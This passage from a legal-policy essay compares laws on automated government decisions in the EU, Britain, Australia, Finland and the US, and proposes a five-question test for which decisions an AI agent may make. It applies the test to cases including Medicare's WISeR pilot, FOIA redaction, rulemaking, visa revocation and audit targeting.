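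The right has three exceptions. An organization may automate a decision that is necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorizes with suitable safeguards. For contracts and consent, the safeguards must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Governments mostly need the third exception, and they write the laws it depends on. Article 22 therefore requires them to legislate and to include safeguards, but it does not rule out automating any particular decision. A European Commission proposal from November 2025 to reword the article would keep the third exception.

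Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, and replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new provisions, which took effect in early 2026, reverse the default. An organization may now make significant decisions automatically unless they rely on sensitive data, in which case it still needs consent or another special ground. It must tell the person about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. The Act makes similar changes to the rules on data that the police use.

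The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if no human was *meaningfully* involved in it. This makes it harder to avoid the safeguards by having an official sign 400 notices a day. But ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, and could set the standard low.

Even when data protection law permits a machine to make a decision, the statute that grants the power to decide must also allow it. A British minister who wants a machine to decide visa applications therefore has to show that the statute allows this, and Sales warned government lawyers not to assume that it does.

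### Statutes that say whose decision it is

Some legislatures have dealt with that problem. Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the Secretary, who heads the responsible department, use computer programs for any purpose for which the Secretary may make decisions. A program's decision is "taken to be a decision made by the Secretary". The Migration Act has a similar provision for the immigration minister.

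These provisions avoid the difficulty in *Pintarich*, where the court held that a letter nobody had thought about was not a decision. A recipient knows whose decision to challenge, and the department can't disown it. But nothing in the wording of section 6A excludes discretion or limits the section to fixed rules. It makes the Secretary formally responsible for an unlimited number of decisions that the Secretary never sees.

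Such a provision also can't make an unlawful method lawful. Robodebt's income averaging would have been just as unlawful if the Secretary had done the calculations by hand.

Britain's Social Security Act 1998 contains a slightly better version, which at least requires a responsible person. It allows a decision to be made by a computer "for whose operation such an officer is responsible", but does not require that officer to know anything about the individual case.

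An Estonian AI taskforce went furthest in treating attribution as simple. According to the TemaNord report, the taskforce saw no need for a general AI law in 2019 because no "super agents" operated independently of people, so anything an AI system did could be attributed to its user. That assumption was reasonable then, but it is a poor one for agents that choose their own methods.

Australia has been slow to go beyond attribution. The royal commission on Robodebt recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with clear routes to review, plain-language explanations and independent scrutiny of the algorithms. The government accepted this and began consulting on it in November 2024. A narrower reform takes effect on December 10, 2026, when organizations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, must disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of personal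 information they use in automated decisions that could significantly affect people. This will help journalists and researchers more than people whose payments have just stopped, because those people are unlikely to start by reading a privacy policy.

### The American memo on high-impact AI

The main American rules on the government's own use of AI are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), a memorandum that OMB issued under the number M-25-21. The White House's *Fact Sheet* describes the memorandum as a departure from the previous administration's "risk-averse approach".

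The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that serves as the principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memo presumes that many uses qualify, including identifying criminal suspects, assessing prisoners for parole, deciding who remains eligible for benefits and imposing penalties on recipients. A use can be high-impact even if a person oversees it. This is sensible, because an agency could otherwise avoid the rules by adding a reviewer who has no time to check the AI's work.

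An agency must test a high-impact AI system before using it, assess its likely effects, train its operators and monitor the results. Someone inside the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. People affected must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document all this, and must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply.

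The memo has large exceptions. It doesn't cover national security systems, and it exempts limited pilots from the minimum practices if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. The officer may also waive a practice that would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, but may not delegate that power. This is the memo's one clear rule against delegation, and it applies to decisions to suspend safeguards, not to decisions about members of the public.

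No use is forbidden outright. An agency could use AI as the principal basis for a decision to detain someone if it followed the required practices and other laws allowed this.

The American memo also leaves out systems that follow only rules written by people, while Finland lets only those systems make decisions. Officials can inspect a written rule before it affects anyone, which supports Finland's approach. The memo's exclusion also has a reason, since learned models need more testing. But Robodebt's averaging was a written rule, so the memo would not cover a U.S. federal program that used the same arithmetic.

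### How the rules compare

The first row of the table gives the American contracting rules as a benchmark.

| Rule | Discretion | Effect on third parties | Human review | Named responsible official | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US contracting rules | Reserved unless guidance limits it and officials oversee it | Reserved if it significantly affects life, liberty or property | Before the decision, and meaningful | An official must decide | Arrest and sentencing reserved |
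| Finland, section 124 | Helps make a power "significant" | Serious interference with rights reserved | Legal remedies must remain | Not required | Independent power to use force reserved |
| Finland, chapter 8b | Excluded unless a person assesses it first | An approval that concerns another party needs a route to review | Afterwards, on request | Not on the notice | Act excludes police investigations |
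| Germany, section 35a | Excluded | No separate test | Ordinary remedies | Not required | No separate test |
| France, 2018 decision | Rules must be set in advance | No separate test | On appeal, not by algorithm alone | Authority must be able to explain | No separate test |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No test | Applies to legal or similarly significant effects | Required for contracts and consent, and "suitable safeguards" otherwise | Not required | Separate EU law for police |
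| Britain, 2025 Act | No test | Same as the GDPR | Afterwards, on request | Not required | Similar rules for police |
| Australia, section 6A | Allowed | No test | Ordinary remedies | Decision counts as the Secretary's | No test |
| US memo M-25-21 | No test | Applies to significant effects | Afterwards, "when appropriate" | An official accepts the risk | Allowed with safeguards |

In some countries, laws on machine decisions come closest to outsourcing law in how they treat discretion. Germany, Finland and France all require somebody to settle the choices before the machine starts. Under the data protection laws and the American memo, the effect on the person determines when safeguards apply, but it doesn't rule anything out.

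The coercion column supports the comparison least. Outsourcing law treats force as special, but most of these laws barely cover it, partly because they govern paperwork and other statutes determine who may arrest or imprison people. The gap does not imply that machines may use force.

### Review after the decision

These laws differ most clearly from the contracting rules on final approval. The contracting rules require an official to exercise judgment before a decision takes effect, whereas Finland, Austria and Britain let a machine decide against someone, who can then ask for a person to review the decision.

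Finnish lawmakers had a fair reason not to require an official to approve each result in advance. When a case involves only a birth date and an age limit, the official would have nothing to add, and paying someone to approve the result would defeat the purpose of automating. But this reason depends on the law's other condition, that the case needs no individual consideration. Austria's law allows AI as well as fixed rules, so the official who handles an objection may be the first person to consider how the law applies to the claimant.

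Later review also depends on people asking for it. Suppose a machine issues 10,000 refusals and 300 of them are wrong. If a third of the people wrongly refused object and all of them win, 200 mistakes remain. An official who checked all 10,000 refusals beforehand and caught half the errors would leave 150, but would have to read far more files. Later review is more efficient by these numbers, but the people least able to respond to a notice are the most likely to be among the 200 still wrongly refused.

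In Finland, an authority may not enforce a decision while the recipient can still ask for correction, unless an exception applies or another statute provides otherwise. This pause works much like the delay in *Alpine*.

The Finnish law improves on outsourcing law by treating favorable decisions differently. The contracting rules reserve the power to bind the government whether the result helps or hurts the person concerned, but Finland doesn't require a route to human review when a machine grants what somebody asked for. German law sometimes goes further and treats a permit as granted, without any decision, if the authority misses a deadline. The Interior Ministry now wants to use this rule more often, with a three-month deadline, according to Seyfferth (2026), in *BMI plant*. A person who receives what she applied for has little need of a hearing, although an undeserved approval can still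 cost taxpayers money or harm a neighbor.

The value of reviewing a refusal later depends on the reviewer. Finland does not let a machine decide a request for correction, and France does not let an authority decide an appeal by algorithm alone, but neither rule guarantees that an official's review will be meaningful.

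## The criteria applied to six government uses of AI

Most laws on automated decisions set conditions for using a machine, and few of them name a decision that a machine may never make. Scholars have been bolder. In their Non-Delegable Core, Engin and colleagues reserve for people any decision that does at least one of four things:

1. determines fundamental rights;
2. exercises coercive power;
3. has irreversible consequences;
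4. needs moral judgment about circumstances that nobody could fully specify in advance.

In these cases a human must take part in making the decision, and supervising from a distance or checking results afterwards is not enough. Engin and colleagues expect officials to be more tempted to delegate as AI improves, because it is harder to second-guess a system that is usually right. They leave others to work out where the boundary lies in fields such as welfare and immigration.

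They also consider the objection that a system's decisions are really human ones because people write the rules it applies. They reply that prior rules can't settle decisions of this sort. That is true by definition for the fourth kind of decision, but not for the others. For example, a rule might require an agency to destroy any poultry flock that tests positive for a certain virus. Destroying the flock is irreversible, but the decision requires no judgment once the test result is known.

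Caputo's 2025 paper on AI governance more tentatively suggests that some areas might be best left non-delegable. It offers critical risk thresholds for AI systems and the military use of autonomous AI as candidates because of their significance for human life. Even there, Caputo would let AI systems design the rules under significant human instruction and oversight, so the proposal is closer to conditions on delegation than a ban. He also points to the Supreme Court's "major questions" cases, which require Congress to be extremely explicit when it delegates a matter of great importance. By analogy, an agency might need express permission from the legislature before delegating its most important decisions to an AI agent.

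Outsourcing law supports the item on coercion best, since American, British and French rules all treat the use of force as a special case. It gives some support to the item on fundamental rights. The American definition covers acts that significantly affect life, liberty or property, and Finland's constitution allows only officials to interfere seriously with basic rights. Contextual moral judgment is close to discretion, but American contracting rules let officials narrow discretion by writing guidance. Engin and colleagues would not accept such guidance as a substitute for a human decision.

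The contracting lists have no entry for irreversible decisions. The FAR reserves even the award of a small contract for government officials, although the agency can later terminate that contract. Reversibility does matter in *Alpine* and the due process cases, but mainly for deciding when a review must happen. A ban on delegating irreversible decisions would also be too broad, because almost any delay makes somebody lose time they can't get back. Irreversibility works better as a reason to require review before a decision takes effect.

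### Five questions in order

The criteria from outsourcing law are easier to apply as a sequence of questions:

1. **Is the power coercive by nature?** If so, an official must decide. An agent may gather evidence or raise objections.
2. **Does the decision bind a third party?** If not, ordinary management is enough. If it does, the agency owes that person notice and a prompt way to correct mistakes. The more serious or lasting the loss, the stronger the case for review before the decision takes effect.
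3. **Does it need discretion?** If not, an agent may decide. If officials have set a range of acceptable results and check how the agent uses it, the agent may decide within that range. Otherwise it may only prepare the decision.
4. **Does an official meaningfully review it before it takes effect?** If so, the official is the one deciding, which resolves most worries about the agent's discretion.
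5. **Who answers for it?** If nobody does, the agency must appoint someone with the power to stop the agent before using it. If the law gives the decision to a particular officer, the agent can't make it at all.

The question about coercion comes first because neither guidance nor an appeal can make an agent the right decision-maker for a coercive power. An agent cannot be used, however well it performs, if the power is coercive or if the law requires a particular officer to exercise it. A legislature could change the law on who must exercise the power, and might allow narrow emergency exceptions for coercive powers. Open-ended discretion rules out an agent only until officials write adequate guidance or review the cases themselves. The remaining answers impose conditions on the agent's use.

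### Formulas and public records

Suppose a public pension pays 1.5 percent of a worker's average salary for each year of service. A worker who averaged $50,000 over 30 years gets $22,500 a year. The decision binds her but requires no discretion, so a machine may make it if she can see the figures and get a mistake corrected. The agency hardly needs an AI agent for this, except perhaps to establish the facts when two employers report different salaries.

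Automated systems can get even simple tasks wrong. The Center for Progressive Reform points to systematic errors by such systems in Arkansas, Idaho, Texas, Michigan and Wisconsin, and at the federal Department of Homeland Security.

The Freedom of Information Act requires federal agencies to disclose records on request, but lets them withhold some material, for example to protect privacy or national security. *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a Washington Post investigation into AI tools for blacking out such material. Customs and Border Protection is acquiring one from Google, the Interior Department uses Microsoft's, and the Justice Department uses tools from Veritone.

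If an agency's policy is to publish its inspection reports in full, an AI agent may send them out, and the FAR's exception for routine releases would let a contractor do the same. Redaction often needs judgment. For example, a complaint about a machine on a meatpacking plant's night shift may identify the worker who wrote it even with his name removed, if only one person runs that machine at night.

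Releasing a page by mistake is much worse here than withholding one by mistake. If the agent withholds a page it should have released, the requester can appeal and may get it in a few months. If it releases the complaint, the worker's employer will know who wrote it, and no appeal can undo that. The worker didn't ask for the records and may not know that anyone else did. Both cases involve the same discretion, so the third question doesn't distinguish them, but irreversibility does. The agent could propose redactions in any file, with an official approving the release of anything that might identify a private person.

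### Drafting a regulation and issuing one

In December 2025 the Department of Transportation showed more than 100 of its staff how Google's Gemini could write proposed regulations. One attendee told ProPublica that the presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work. When the presenter tried it on a topic from the audience, Gemini produced what looked like a notice of a proposed rule, but one staffer recalled that it lacked the regulation itself. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told a later meeting that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. "We want good enough," he said. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished when ProPublica reported the plan in January 2026.

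*AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) describes more modest uses. By August the department was using agentic AI to sort public comments and detect their sentiment, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a tool for assessing whether each commenter supported a proposed rule.

Drafting easily passes the first two questions because a draft binds nobody. But it involves a great deal of discretion, so whether it can be delegated to AI depends on the review. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, proposes that agencies not use a model's output when checking it would take as much effort as doing the work. For example, a lawyer can check a claim that a rule is consistent with one court case, but checking that it is consistent with every relevant case means doing the research again.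 Ascher also wants agencies to generate no more text than their staff can review.

By that standard, a draft produced in 20 minutes saves less time than it appears to. If it is 120 pages long and makes 300 factual or legal claims that each take ten minutes to check, the review takes 50 hours. The department also has fewer people to do the review, having lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys, in about a year.

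Sorting comments has a similar problem. A trucking company might write, "We support this rule, but the brake test doesn't work below freezing." A sentiment tool would probably file the comment under support, and the agency might then overlook the one sentence it is legally obliged to consider.

Issuing a regulation, by contrast, sets policy and binds people who never agreed to it. The Supreme Court has treated rulemaking as significant authority, which belongs to appointed officers. In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis add an argument from the Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute on how federal agencies act. The Act requires agencies to consider the material before them and give their reasons, and Ascher and Lewis read this as requiring real human deliberation. A proposal from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the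 Trump administration's cost-cutting team, allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated plan to repeal rules, and a hundredth of a second for each public comment. Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional, but a hundredth of a second seems too short to count as considering a comment.

An agent may therefore prepare a regulation but not issue one. It may be hard to prove which it did. Will (2026), in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, reports that under National Archives guidance, record-keeping rules don't cover staff who use AI for "personal convenience". A court might have the signed rule but no record of the prompt behind it. Agencies may also be unable to explain the tool. The Yale Journal on Regulation argues that the federal rules for buying commercial products are poorly suited to making vendors disclose how they trained a model, and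 that agencies that buy a model under those rules generally can't meet their duty to explain a regulation.

### Taking away a visa or a license

American immigration law lets a consular officer or the Secretary of State revoke a visa at any time, at their discretion, and courts can seldom review the decision. Revocation can make a student who is already in the country deportable, so it comes close to coercion even though it doesn't detain anyone.

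Suppose an agent compares visa holders with arrest records and finds a student whom police arrested after a fight. The prosecutor dropped the case because the student had been trying to stop the fight. The agent could collect these facts for an official, but it should not revoke the visa, because the statute sets no range of acceptable results and names the officers who may act. The agency could solve the problem of discretion by writing internal guidance, but the statute would still allow only the named officers to act.

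License decisions vary more, depending on the ground for taking the license away. If a trucking company automatically loses its license when its insurance lapses, an agent could send a warning and record the loss 30 days later if no new policy arrives. If a nurse is accused of being "unfit to practice", an official has to decide. Federal law requires agencies to give most license holders notice and a chance to comply before beginning proceedings, with exceptions for willful violations and urgent public safety. In an emergency, an agent might suspend a license for a few hours while it alerts an official, much as the German nurses could lock a door until a doctor took over.

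### Medicare and companies that earn money from refusals

Prior authorization means that a doctor needs an insurer's approval before treating a patient. Traditional Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for older people, has rarely required it. On January 1, 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in six states, which CMS plans to run until the end of 2031. The pilot covers more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections in the spine. Private technology companies use AI to help review the requests.

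A doctor can ask for approval first, or treat the patient and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. Either way, the regional contractor that pays the claims must follow the company's decision. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) therefore concluded that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies. GAO found that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress as a rule, but did not decide whether the delegation was lawful. The regional contractors are also private insurers, so the authority moved from one kind of company to another.

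GAO's reasoning matters well beyond Medicare because it relied in part on court decisions holding that a change of decision-maker can substantially affect people's rights, even if the criteria stay the same. An agency that replaces its caseworkers with an AI agent may therefore find it hard to describe the change as purely internal.

The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the payment for refusing a request starts from average Medicare spending on that service in the region. CMS then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's accuracy and speed. Suppose the average is $4,000 and the company's share comes to 10 percent. The company earns $400 if it refuses the request and nothing if it approves. CMS withholds or takes back the $400 if the refusal is overturned. But if a quarter of doubtful refusals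 are overturned, the company still earns an average of $300 for each doubtful refusal, before review costs and any penalty for poor quality.

The regional contractors have no such incentive, because CMS pays them for the cost of their reviews. The companies' incentive is the kind of interest that troubled the Supreme Court in *Tumey*, and it would exist even if the companies used no AI.

As safeguards, CMS requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal, lets doctors resubmit a request as often as they like, and audits the results. These rules formally prevent the AI from refusing a request on its own, but the clinician reviews on behalf of a company that profits from refusals, and no government official has to agree before a refusal takes effect.

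The first months went badly. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes warning letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies. One company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when its limit was three. Another had sent no decision letters, and CMS questioned a third company's "denial patterns". Two of the companies replied and largely blamed a rushed start. Hospitals in Washington State said that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks just to get approved.

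In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) sees evidence of widespread delays and denials, along with reports of patient harm. Cohen works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that sued CMS to get the records. As Hanson notes, the warning letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. They also don't show that the AI misjudged medical files, because unsent letters and a broken website are ordinary administrative failures.

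WISeR is a hard case because two of the criteria conflict. When an agent proposes to end someone's food assistance, waiting for an official protects her, because the payments continue in the meantime. But under WISeR, a patient who needs an injection for back pain goes without it while she waits. Meaningful review requires more people to look at her request, and each may add to the delay that harms her.

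The best solution is to treat approvals and refusals differently, as Finnish law partly does. An agent could approve a request at once if the records meet Medicare's coverage criteria, but only a clinician who works for the government or earns a flat fee could refuse one. If nobody decided within three days, the request would count as approved. Medicare would then pay for some useless procedures, and CMS might have to exempt services where fraud is common from this rule. Still, Medicare chose to require the review, and it would bear the cost of delays.

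The pilot's future is uncertain. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. A House committee had approved a ban on funding it, but the bill stalled, and the temporary spending law that keeps the program running expires on December 11, 2026.

### Choosing whom to investigate

Tax authorities can't audit everyone, so ranking people by risk is an obvious use for AI. The IRS already uses older models to flag returns. Goldberg writes that the Environmental Protection Agency is also moving toward using AI to help choose enforcement targets, though more slowly than expected.

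A ranking doesn't legally bind anyone, and most people never learn where they stand in it, but how harmful it is on the second question depends on what officials do with it. Suppose one agent produces two lists. The first contains 5,000 tax returns for auditors to examine. A taxpayer on it will have to spend a weekend looking for receipts, but she can still show that she owes nothing. The second contains 50 addresses for immigration officers to visit in the morning. If the officers detain whoever they find there, the agent has in practice chosen whom to detain, and that choice is part of the coercive power itself.

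The same software can therefore be acceptable in one office and unacceptable in another. In immigration enforcement, an agent may assemble records, but an officer needs independent reasons for choosing a person. If officers work down the agent's list, the agent is largely making the choice, even if the list is called advice.

Agencies can delegate more in tax audits, provided that officials decide what the agent should look for when it ranks returns. An agent told to find the returns most likely to contain an error may pick many low-income families, because mistakes in claiming family tax credits are common and easy to prove. One told to find the largest unpaid sums will probably pick more business owners. Choosing between these goals is a decision about enforcement policy, and the FAR reserves policy and program priorities for officials.

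Rankings can also appear to confirm themselves. If auditors examine only the returns that the agent selects, they will find errors only in those returns, and an agent that learns from the results will become more confident in its choices. Engin and colleagues make the same point about predictive policing systems that recalibrate on their own outputs. The tax authority could select a tenth of its audits at random to show what the agent was missing, but this would mean auditing more honest people.

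### The results

The table separates issuing a regulation from drafting one, and splits the last two uses because the answers differ within them.

| Use | Coercive by nature? | Binds a third party? | Needs discretion? | Official review before it takes effect | Who should answer | May an AI agent decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating a benefit by formula | No | Yes | No | Unnecessary if correction is quick | Head of the program | Yes, with notice and correction |
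| Releasing routine records | No | Sometimes, if they name people | Not if policy already makes them public | Needed if they might identify someone | Records officer | Yes, for records already listed as public |
| Drafting a regulation | No | No | Yes | Essential | Official who adopts the draft | No, but it may prepare the draft |
| Issuing a regulation | No | Yes | Yes | An officer must decide | Appointed officer | **Excluded** |
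| Medicare prior authorization | No | Yes | Often | Needed for refusals | CMS, though companies now decide | It may approve but not refuse |
| Revoking a visa | Close to it | Yes | Yes, almost without limit | An officer must decide | Consular officer or Secretary of State | **Excluded** |
| Revoking a license | No | Yes | Depends on the ground | Needed unless the ground is fixed | Licensing official | Only on fixed grounds, after notice |
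| Ranking for tax audits | No | Not directly | Yes | Officials set the aim and test the results | Head of enforcement | It may rank under those conditions |
| Ranking for immigration enforcement | Yes, if it settles whom to detain | In effect | Yes | An officer needs independent reasons | Officer who orders the detention | **Excluded** from choosing the person |

### One mistake in thousands of files

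All five questions consider one decision at a time, so they can miss a mistake that an agent repeats in every file.

A recent lawsuit shows how easily this could happen. Sidley's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) describes a challenge to the termination of more than 1,400 federal grants because they related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). During the review, government staff gave grant descriptions to ChatGPT and asked it to say whether each one related "at all" to DEI, answering yes or no with a brief explanation. A question that broad could flag a grant for cataloging a Black composer's letters.

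The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination between viewpoints. The court rejected this argument and ruled against the government. Tech Policy Press reads the decision as treating the model as a tool and not as an "independent, intervening actor". The ruling held the government accountable for the result, but it came only after the government had terminated the grants.

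Average error rates do not show this danger. Suppose an office has 10,000 files, and its caseworkers have a 2 percent chance of making a mistake in each one, independent of the others. The office will make about 200 mistakes, and almost always between 160 and 240. Now suppose an agent makes no careless mistakes but has a 2 percent chance of misunderstanding a rule that applies to every file. The expected number of mistakes is still 200, but the actual number will be either zero or 10,000, and the office will not have enough hearing officers to correct 10,000 mistakes.

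This isn't entirely unique to AI. Robodebt repeated one bad formula, and a misleading training manual can misdirect a whole office. But people can read a formula or a manual, whereas an agent's misunderstanding may not be written down anywhere.

Different offices can also make the same mistake. If a state's food-assistance and unemployment programs run agents on the same underlying model, both may misread the same unusual pay slip, and a family could lose both payments in one week. If each program used its own caseworkers, the second office would probably read the slip correctly even if the first did not. A second agent that checks the first is also less useful if it shares the model, because it may accept the same wrong answer. This is a practical reason to doubt AI oversight of AI, in addition to Engin and colleagues' objection that such oversight never ends with a responsible person.

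Engin and colleagues address the wider problem by including in their Non-Delegable Core both individual decisions and harmful patterns that are visible only across many decisions. They require an institution with the power to correct these patterns to monitor for them continuously. Their main example is online content moderation, but the idea suits benefit files at least as well. The contracting rules help less, because they mostly sort functions before an agency signs a contract.

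An agency could add a sixth question about how many people one mistake could affect before anybody noticed. To keep that number low, it could start the agent on a few hundred files and have caseworkers decide a random sample without seeing the agent's answers. If the agent mishandles 2 percent of files, a sample of 200 has about a 98 percent chance of including at least one mishandled file. If the mistake affects only one file in a thousand, a sample of that size will miss it about four times out of five, so the agency would need to sample more heavily among small groups, such as people with unusual jobs or foreign documents.

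It should also change what happens after a successful appeal. Correcting individual debts did not stop Robodebt. When an appeal shows that an agent has misread a type of pay slip, the agency should find every other file with that type of slip and correct them all, without waiting for people to complain. The search might take an afternoon, whereas finding 200 unrelated mistakes by caseworkers would mean rereading all 10,000 files.
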